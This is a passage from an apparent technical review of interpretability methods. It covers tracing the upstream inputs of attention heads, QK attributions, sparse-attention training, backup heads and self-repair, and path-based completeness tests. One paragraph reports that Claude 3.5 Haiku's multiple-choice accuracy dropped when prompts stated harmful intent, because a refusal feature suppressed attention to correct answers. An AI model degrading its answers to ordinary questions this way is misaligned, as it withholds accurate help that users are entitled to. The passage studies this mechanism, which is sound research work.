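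An ordinary composition score would miss senders whose signals change on the way. The researchers therefore estimated how a small change in an earlier head's output alters the decision head's input at the same token, averaging over 7,813 positions in ordinary text. If J is the matrix that describes this average change, the score is

‖uᵀ J W_OV‖ / ‖J W_OV‖

Its square is the share of the sender's transported output that lies along u. In a model as wide as Llama-3 8B, whose stream has 4,096 entries, a random direction would typically score about 0.016.

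The highest-scoring heads were generally several layers before the decision head, and heads in the layers immediately before it scored lower. The researchers also used patching. They made a second version of each passage that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person", then swapped attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions, one layer at a time. The layers with the largest effects were again several layers before the decision head.

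The match is only between broad groups of layers, so by itself it is modest evidence. The interventions are much stronger evidence. When Sun and colleagues patched the earlier layers but held the decision heads' attention at its previous values, most of the effect on the answer disappeared. When they copied only the altered attention into an otherwise normal run, much of the effect returned. In each model, they also patched eight earlier heads together, chosen because they attend to the passage and influence the answer. This closed between 12 and 72 percent of the gap in the right answer's probability between the two versions, depending on the model and the direction of the patch. The eight heads are clearly part of the route, but in several cases most of the effect must also involve other components.

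### Training the model to have fewer connections

If most heads write something that most receivers can read, another option is to change the model so that fewer connections remain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this by training an existing model further. The method adds a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. Each gate is open or closed, with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and a closed gate blocks all information from the source token. Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit.

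Each connection they count links two tokens within one head, not a sender and a receiver. In GPT-2, only 0.22 percent of these links stayed open, and the loss (the average prediction error) rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44 percent stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

Fewer links also meant that fewer heads were needed to explain a behaviour. On a prompt that repeats a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 percent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, but only 9 for the sparse version's. Across several tasks in the two models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

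The gates narrow the search for upstream components most on the value side. If a receiver has one open gate at the final token, earlier components can affect it through its values only by writing at that gate's source position. The gates narrow the search less for keys because they apply after the softmax. The key at a blocked position still counts towards the softmax denominator, so a sender that writes there can still change how strongly the receiver attends to the open position.

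A sparse model may also solve a task differently from the original. Draye and colleagues trained two small models to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with the sparsity penalty. Both gave correct answers, but the ordinary model spread information across all tokens, while the sparse one attended first to the digits it had to add and then, only when needed, to the carried digit. The senders found in a sparse model are good candidates to test in the original, but a researcher still has to path-patch the original to show that its heads use the same inputs.

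## Tracing attention to features in large models

A complete list of the heads that feed a receiver may not show what information they pass to it. Franco and colleagues traced the indirect object task in four languages and found that the circuits shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. A diagram of heads and edges could therefore look the same for two languages even though the receiver reads different directions of the residual stream in each.

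Researchers can label each feature a sparse autoencoder learns by looking at the texts that activate it. They can then describe a head's input, for example as "the last token was 'Aunt'", as well as identify its source. Kamath and colleagues used this approach in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Luger and colleagues later examined individual heads in the same model.

### What attribution graphs left out

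Kamath and colleagues extended Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model reached one output on one prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each edge gives the linear effect of one node on a later one. The features came from transcoders, networks trained to imitate MLP layers using features that are rarely active. The researchers froze the attention patterns at their recorded values to keep the edges linear.

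Freezing the attention patterns meant that the graphs didn't show why heads attended where they did, and adding up the effects of all heads hid which heads carried an edge. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph's strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output showed that the model had copied the name from there, but not how the model had found it. Kamath and colleagues say this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts.

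### QK attributions

The new method trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. At position p, the stream becomes

x(p) = Σ_i a_i(p) v_i + b + e(p)

Here a_i(p) is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant bias, and e(p) is the reconstruction error, the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Since the attention score is bilinear, both sides can be expanded:

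score(d,s) = [Σ_i a_i(d) v_i + b + e(d)]ᵀ W_QK [Σ_j a_j(s) v_j + b + e(s)] / √d_head

where d_head is the number of entries in a query. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pairing of a query-side item with a key-side item. For two features, the term is

a_i(d) a_j(s) v_iᵀ W_QK v_j / √d_head

These terms are the QK attributions, and the researcher lists them by size. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) splits each term into a fixed potential, which depends only on the weights, and the two activations, which determine how much that potential matters on a given prompt.

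The terms add up exactly to the score only because they include the error. If the largest term pairs a query feature with e(s), the researcher learns that something at position s attracts the head's attention, but not what it is.

### Head loadings

Several earlier heads and MLPs may contribute to one feature, so QK attributions do not identify the senders. Head loadings fill this gap by dividing an edge between two features among the heads that carry it. For an edge from feature i at position s to feature j at position d in the next layer, the loading of a head is

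a_i(s) a_j(d) (v_jᵀ W_OV v_i) A(d,s)

The loading is large if the head attends strongly from d to s and its W_OV matrix maps feature i's direction to feature j's. Any remaining effect goes through the MLP or the residual connection.

This formula covers only one layer because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a signal has 33 options at each layer, since it can go through any one head or bypass attention. Over ten layers, there are about 1.5 quadrillion routes, even without counting the token positions a signal might visit. Placing features at every layer splits these routes into single-layer steps, so an edge can still involve several heads in the same layer but not a chain of heads across layers.

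Kamath and colleagues also tried autoencoders on the attention outputs and transcoder-like replacements for the attention layers. Both accumulated errors across layers until the error nodes dominated the graph. Autoencoders on the residual stream had less error, but the effects through MLPs were no longer linear. An edge that passes through an MLP may therefore be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied.

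Draye and colleagues kept the transcoders and measured each head's share of an edge by removing all paths through that head and seeing how much the edge weakened. In ordinary GPT-2, dozens of heads can carry a single edge. In the version they trained to have sparse attention, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90 percent of an edge across ten graphs, and the computation took minutes instead of hours.

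### Induction on "Aunt Sally"

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the name from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggested that they attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. The keys at "Sally" included the information that this was the name of an aunt or uncle, whereas in the textbook induction mechanism the token to be copied barely affects where the head attends.

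To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads in the model. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in these heads' keys without changing the values. The model stopped performing induction and suggested generic names for aunts instead. Since the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, this is good evidence that the features help them attend to the right position.

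The next step upstream was to trace how information about "Aunt" reached "Sally". Most edges between those two tokens connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was 'Aunt'" feature, and nearly all the strong ones went through the same few heads. This resembles what a previous-token head does, but the attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The steering experiment changed only the later heads' keys, so the evidence for this earlier step comes from attributions alone.

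In an example with a longer name, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". Two separate feature matches contribute to the attention. The query's "Mary" feature matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the query matches the same feature in the key. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributes little. A counterfactual that replaced the first "Mary" with "Jane" would remove the "Mary" match but probably leave much of the "aunt or uncle" match, so patching with it could underestimate how much the head depends on earlier components.

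Luger and colleagues applied the same kind of attribution to the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and its key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although this matching is unusual, the head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads in the middle layers match translations, antonyms or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

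### Antonyms in two models

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features in the relevant heads' queries, the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. The queries therefore carry much of the information that the answer should be an opposite.

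Draye and colleagues studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in GPT-2. Five heads accounted for 80 percent of the connection from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty heads in the ordinary one. Their findings only partly match those from Haiku, although they describe the two as agreeing. In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features acted mainly through the keys, while the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed tokens.

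### Multiple choice and a trace that stops

Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carry this letter to the end of the prompt attend to option B because its keys contain "correct answer" features. These features match a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also match the query's constant bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions.

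Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some runs also added them to A or C. This steering changed the model's answer, which supports the claim that the heads use these features to choose an option.

They then tried to find out where the "correct answer" features come from. A feature on the "1945" token representing 1945 as the end of the war seemed to contribute, as did "end of World War 2" features on the question. But reconstruction error obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not determine how the model combined the question with the answer. The trace supports the claim that the late heads select an option already marked as correct, but not that they work out which option is correct. The presence of the mark suggests that earlier components do much of the computation that identifies the correct option.

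Attention heads may not attend to the right option even when a feature marks it as correct. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test with 129 two-option questions in which Haiku's accuracy fell from 100 to 48.1 percent when the prompt began with a statement of harmful intent. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93 percent of cases, but a refusal feature in the query interacted negatively with harm-related features in the keys, which lowered the attention scores. Weakening the refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features, so tracing only the inputs to those features would have missed the cause.

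*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that the mark is also unavailable when the options come before the question, because the model cannot determine which option is correct while processing them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8 percent of a set of science questions correctly in this format, compared with 98.6 percent when the question came first. Nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer in both formats, and two smaller Llama models gave the same result on simpler tasks.

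This is a strong objection to the idea that models always rely on a "correct answer" mark, but a weaker one to the Haiku result, because the same heads could use different inputs in the two formats. When the options come first, their keys contain no information about the question, so a head that attends to the right option must get that information through its query. The post acknowledges that a list of heads with direct effects cannot distinguish two circuits that share those heads.

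Two later findings make this explanation more plausible. Luger and colleagues projected Haiku's "correct answer" feature through the key weights of one of these heads and found that the result was close to those for features marking other kinds of relevant content, although the features themselves are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Different upstream features can therefore produce almost the same key for the head. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes the answer labels and contents separately, and finds evidence that models first choose an answer by its content and then connect it to a letter.

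### Checking yes-or-no statements

Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it does.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features on the "banana" token, but the differences between those inputs did not explain the different answers. The two cases differed mainly in which heads carried the edges. Kamath and colleagues call one group concordance heads and the other discordance heads.

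| Query feature | Key feature | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red | Banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

To test this, they took the prompt with "yellow", suppressed one "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and added one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but needs to fail only one to count as wrong.

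The same heads responded to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers spaced 5 apart matched the "5", which raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads. Replacing "5" with "6" reversed the effects. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum. The arithmetic evidence is weaker than the evidence for the banana prompt because it consists only of attention patterns and attributions.

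In the multiple-choice case, the heads read a judgement that earlier components had made. In the banana case, the heads appear to make the judgement themselves, through their query-key match. It is still unclear how much of the model's knowledge about bananas is in these heads' weights and how much earlier layers have added at the "banana" token.

### Limits of the method

Reconstruction error can end any trace, as it did in the multiple-choice case. One measure of this problem is the share of influence from input to output that passes through no error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a new way of training transcoders raised this share by only 0.04 over a standard method with the same number of active features, so the problem remains.

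Another approach also replaces the attention layers with learned features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind, built for Qwen3-1.7B by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and lists the query and key features behind each attention feature. The team had already interpreted query-key matches through features in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Luger and colleagues caution that the replacement learns new query-key circuits and may split one head's behaviour across many features. Its explanations therefore need testing on the original heads.

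In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) divide the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and attribute high attention scores to query and key features that align within them. This kind of study is also possible on more models than in 2025. Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* in June 2026 that its version of HeadVis, Luger and colleagues' tool for inspecting heads, covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

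QK attributions also make it hard to see why a head attends to one position over another. A match that raises the score of every name equally may have the largest attribution without explaining why the head attended to "Sally" rather than another name. Subtracting the attributions at a competing position would remove this shared term, but the researcher has to know which position to compare. Luger and colleagues note that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score, and that studying one pair of tokens at a time would never reveal this.

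Position is another gap. In models that rotate queries and keys, it affects the attention score but doesn't appear in any feature. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in the "Aunt Sally" case. They expected it to matter if the text contained several names with titles, because "Sally" should then attend to the nearest title. Franco and colleagues' transformation of the residual stream accounts for the rotation, but it makes a feature's contribution vary with its position.

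Finally, the researchers had to steer 3 to 10 percent of all heads, so it is hard to attribute the effect to any one of them. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. The "Aunt Sally" intervention is therefore evidence about a group of heads. Reversing a yes-or-no answer with a single head is more specific evidence, but the researchers had to scale that head's output. The result shows what the head can do when amplified, not how much the model normally relies on it.

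## How upstream searches go wrong and how to notice

When a head is missing, later heads may compensate for it, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and this can make an important sender look unimportant. Other errors make an unimportant sender look important, or produce a list of senders that holds only for one set of prompts.

### Later heads that compensate

Ablating all three Name Movers in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, so Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the ablated model. They found other heads now writing the right name and called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. In the original model, four of the eight already behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the subject.

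*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the takeover on a separate set of prompts. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Compensation can also hide whatever feeds the missing heads. The symptom is a head that contributes a lot directly to the answer but costs little to remove. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures this gap as

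self-repair ≈ direct contribution − actual drop

If a head adds 1.5 to the logit difference and ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.4, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.1. This self-repair grew for Name Mover 9.9 during fine-tuning on the indirect object task, so a list of backup heads may be out of date after further training.

### Do backups switch on, or were they always active?

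Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so trains it to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of this self-repair to the rescaling in layer normalisation and part to a few late MLP neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

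Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Every statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, so the researchers could set these core neurons anywhere on a scale λ, where 1 is the neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit r contributed to the right answer. Between −1 and 1, the result was close to a straight line:

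E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is the response to them. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its γ_r is negative, meaning the unit contributes more as the core signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead give a flat line with a sudden bend. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

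This is good evidence that some compensation is a reduction in opposition that was already present. It also fits the backups' contribution of 0.57 before any ablation, which shows that as a group they were already at least partly active. But the evidence covers only one true-or-false task and one older circuit, in which three of the ten heads did not fit this explanation.

The same scale shows why different ablations can cause very different amounts of compensation. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it at λ = −4, four times as far from the midpoint as using its value from the false statement would. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes its signal far past the opposite answer, and some of the compensation may come from that.

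### Finding the backups

Whichever explanation is right, a backup matters more once the heads it replaces are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this to search for backups:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and record the effect.
2. Ablate the known heads, here the three Name Movers.
3. With those heads still ablated, ablate each candidate again.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

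This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 runs per prompt for the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. The ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.665 for the best score computed in the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much damage this does. Holding layer normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983, which suggests that rescaling adds noise to the search but doesn't create the backups. Results were weaker elsewhere. In twelve tests on four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

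When nobody knows which heads are primary, ablating the suspected components together is a quick first check. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) did this with models that sort sequences. Ablating one of the selected components lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while ablating them all together lowered it by 43.8. Some increase is unsurprising, since the joint test removes more of the model. But in one of the ten runs, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average while the joint ablation lowered it by 73 points, to zero, which adding up the single effects would not have predicted.

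Another check is to delete the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, removed the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85 percent of the behaviour, then repeated the search on the remaining edges. The second search found almost nothing in any of the four models. This makes a second compact circuit unlikely, though according to the paper, a backup spread over many more edges could have escaped the search.

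### What freezing later heads hides

Path patching freezes the heads between sender and receiver, so those heads cannot repair the receiver's input. Heads after the receiver can still compensate in the final run, and freezing them too shows how much they were compensating. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the Name Movers while holding the eight backup heads at their ordinary outputs, and the logit difference was 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond.

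But freezing also hides what the later heads would normally do with the sender's signal. *The Hydra Effect* has a toy model in which a sender writes x and a later component adds something that depends on x. With erasure, the later component always writes −x. With self-repair, it writes nothing unless the sender fails, in which case it supplies the missing value. If the sender normally writes 1, the output is:

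| Intervention | Output with erasure | Output with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the sender | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the sender, freeze the later component | −1 | 0 |
| Remove only the later component | 1 | 1 |

With the later component frozen, removing the sender lowers the output by 1 in both cases, so the test gives the same score to a signal the model uses and one it always deletes. The last row distinguishes the two cases, because removing the later component raises the output if it is an eraser and changes nothing if it is a dormant backup.

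Freezing other components can also hide what triggers a backup head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions on retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Ablating these heads completely made selected backup heads contribute more to the answer. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the later heads' inputs left the backups' contribution almost unchanged or slightly lower. The backups must therefore respond at least partly to changes that reach them through other components, and a test that froze those components would have shown no connection.

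### Senders the search misses

Patching cannot detect a sender whose output is the same on both prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. Their counterfactual prompt changes only the repeated words at the end. A previous-token head therefore writes the same information about the preceding word at the target's position on both prompts, so patching that output has no effect. The search did find previous-token heads, but only because of what they do at the repeated words. Testing what they write at the target would require a second counterfactual that changes the first five words.

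A warning sign that the search has gone wrong is that ablating an input to the receiver destroys the behaviour, but swapping in the input's counterfactual version has no effect. The receiver evidently needs that input. The remedy is to list what the two prompts have in common and write another counterfactual that changes what they share.

A search that tests only heads will also miss any sender that is an MLP. Wang and colleagues' trace had this limitation, which could matter a great deal on other tasks. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false test, the core neurons were all in MLPs, so a list of heads would have left out the units that carried most of the effect. If patching every earlier head's direct edge into the receiver leaves most of the receiver's behaviour intact, that suggests an MLP is a sender. A researcher can then patch the MLPs one at a time while holding the others fixed.

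Two senders can also cancel each other out. If one raises the attention score at the right position by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, patching both together leaves the score unchanged, and a researcher who tests senders in groups could discard both. Ablating each one alone reveals them, unless the second sender depends on the first. In that case, path patching is needed to separate their effects.

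Cancelling effects can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ahmad and colleagues found a counterweight that lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 5.7, compared with a whole-model margin of 18.8 on the same measure. Researchers should keep the sign of every effect and look for negative senders as well as positive ones. If they test discarded edges in random groups, they should redraw the groups several times so that a cancelling pair doesn't always land in the same group.

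### Senders that supply only a constant

A component can affect a receiver without carrying information about the prompt. For example, a head that nearly always attends to the first token may write almost the same vector everywhere. If the receiver relies on that vector as a fixed bias, zeroing the head damages the receiver and makes it look as if the head sends task information. The layer 0 heads that received credit on almost every indirect object prompt may be examples of this.

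In Makou and colleagues' four larger models, the circuits kept at least 80 percent of the original accuracy when the researchers filled in the rest of the model with values from the counterfactual prompt. With average values, the circuits got 14 to 68 percent of answers right, depending on the model. With zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in models with 410 million parameters or more. The gap between averages and zeros suggests that the circuits needed constant input from components the search left out.

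A sender probably supplies a constant if zeroing it has a large effect but replacing its output with a mean or a counterfactual value has almost none. A constant cannot explain why the receiver attends to one name instead of another. Repeating the test on matched prompts without the task is a further check. An unusual replacement value can also disturb the receiver, making a component look like a sender when it isn't one.

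### When different prompts give different circuits

Two searches on different prompts may return different lists of edges, but this does not by itself show that the model uses two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested this by changing only how common the words were. They sorted words into four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control group of words sampled at their natural frequency. They ran ACDC, the pruning algorithm, three times on each group in each of five Pythia models, using new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

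At first, the circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the table below, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the last column, the researchers took edges found for only one group of words, added them to the core that all five groups shared, and compared the improvement on the other groups with the improvement on the group the edges came from.

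| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Improvement on other groups, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. But edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, and most of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of a band's edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the words from another run. In every model except the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99 percent of the gap between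 the shared core and the full circuit.

A study that finds no difference needs evidence that its tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer. Their tests correctly found separate circuits in the six models where direct ablation had already shown that the rules used different components. This makes their main finding of no difference convincing for the edges in this copying task, and a smaller study of subject-verb agreement also supports it. The finding does not rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a head, because the search made a single decision about each edge for all positions.

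Changing the structure of a prompt may matter more than changing its vocabulary. Franco and colleagues found that a Name Mover in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on the order of the names. When two searches disagree, the best test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. If both still work, the edges they don't share are probably interchangeable. In that case, repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs will give a more stable list.

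The evaluation has to keep only the edges the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which is far more lenient. For the shared core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 12 percent with only the selected edges and about 97 percent with all outgoing edges. A circuit can pass the lenient test even if the search identified the wrong receivers for its senders.

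### When a head's role depends on other heads

Single-head tests treat a head's importance as a property of that head alone. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scaled each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trained all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task. They then continued training from those gate values twice, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them.

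A head whose gate stays open under both pressures helps with the task, and one whose gate stays closed under both interferes with it. If the gate simply follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant, at least given the settings of the others. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each task and model:

| Task | Heads that helped in all ten runs | Heads that helped in at least one run |
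|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

The ranges cover the four models. On the syntax task, most heads can help, but almost none are needed in every solution. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may come from how the gates were trained, and the last column is as large as possible because it counts any head that helped even once in ten runs. Even so, a head's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

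In an upstream search, a sender's effect should be reported along with what else was active. If the result matters, it's worth repeating the test with a few other likely senders ablated. It is much safer to describe a sender as a necessary input if its effect stays about the same than if the effect depends on which other senders are active.

### When a ranking fits several explanations

A ranking of heads can be stable without measuring what its name suggests. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding heads responsible for social bias in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method prompts the model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels an answer unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines. It then scores each head by how strongly its output lines up with a direction computed from the response, and selects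 heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

The ranking of heads depended on how the model was asked to answer. In Qwen, head scores from direct answers and from step-by-step answers correlated at only 0.286 to 0.489, depending on how Alam computed the direction, even after a correction for measurement noise. Alam treats this estimate as a rough indication because it rests on just nine unfair step-by-step answers. Llama gave too few such answers to calculate a correlation.

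Better evidence comes from Alam's attempt to find out what the score does measure. Unfair answers are usually short, because picking a group takes fewer words than declining to. A ranking based only on response length correlated with the bias ranking at −0.950 in Qwen, and several other correlations suggested that the method was measuring length. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length, and the length explanation failed. Length accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in the selected heads' score among the brief answers. Across all the answers, the choice among the four prompts accounted for 64 percent.

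This still doesn't show that the heads track bias. Among the brief answers, being unfair and naming a social group had a correlation of 0.95, so the two could not be separated. Ablating the selected heads did not reduce unfairness in any usable test. One ablation in Llama appeared to reduce it by 12.7 points, but it also made 31 percent of the answers impossible to classify, so Alam excluded it.

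The study ranks heads and does not trace edges, but a search for senders has the same problem when a counterfactual prompt changes two things at once. In the indirect object task, for example, a prompt can change both the token signal and the position signal.

A single random control set could make the selected heads look either special or harmless, and Alam recommends using at least ten. Qwen's rate of unfair answers was 0.76 before any ablation, but ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 when Alam ablated random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

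### Symptoms and next tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A head contributes a lot directly, but removing it barely changes the answer | Later components compensate | Freeze the later heads, then ablate candidates again with the first head removed |
| Ablating an input breaks the receiver, but swapping in its counterfactual version does nothing | The needed information is the same on both prompts | Write a counterfactual that changes the earlier text |
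| Patching all the earlier heads leaves the receiver mostly intact | An MLP or embedding supplies the input | Test MLPs and embeddings as senders |
| A group of senders has no effect, but its members do | The senders cancel | Patch each edge separately and keep the signs |
| Zeroing a sender matters, but mean or counterfactual values do not | The sender supplies a constant | Repeat on matched prompts without the task |
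| The gradient score is near zero, but the receiver's attention changes greatly | The softmax is saturated | Patch the edge exactly |
| Repeated searches return different edges | The edges are interchangeable, or the mechanisms differ | Run each circuit on the other's prompts, keeping only the selected edges |
| A sender matters only when certain other heads are missing | The heads are redundant or interact | Repeat the test with different heads ablated |
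| The ranking closely matches one for an unrelated property | The two properties change together | Use prompts in which only one of them changes |

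## Testing whether the upstream account is complete

An account can leave out much of what the receiver uses even if every edge in it passes its own path-patching test. To test the whole set of claimed inputs, a researcher reverses the intervention. They keep the original prompt's activations on the claimed paths, replace those on every other path with activations from a counterfactual prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

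### One copy of the prompt for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define this test for complete paths from the input to the output. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input produces

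G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four places hold the same prompt, this is the original network. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, the researcher puts the counterfactual prompt in x₃ only. The direct path from f₀ to the output keeps its original value, which it wouldn't if the researcher had ablated f₀.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. The network outputs 12 on the original and 0 on the counterfactual.

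| Claim about f₁ | Copies replaced | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses both the input and f₀ | None | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| It uses only f₀'s output | x₂ | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| It uses only the input | x₃ | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| It has no effect | x₂ and x₃ | 3 | 9 | 25% |

The average unexplained effect is the size of the change in the output, averaged over many pairs of prompts. The total effect is the change from replacing the prompt everywhere, here 12, and

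proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect) / (average total effect)

The result can be negative, because replacing some paths can disturb the output more than replacing all of them.

An account that omits f₁ still scores 25 percent in the example, since the paths around f₁ are intact. A study of one head should therefore set zero at the score obtained when only the paths through that head carry the counterfactual. On that scale, the claim that f₁ uses only f₀'s output scores 44 percent, and the claim that it uses only the input scores 11 percent.

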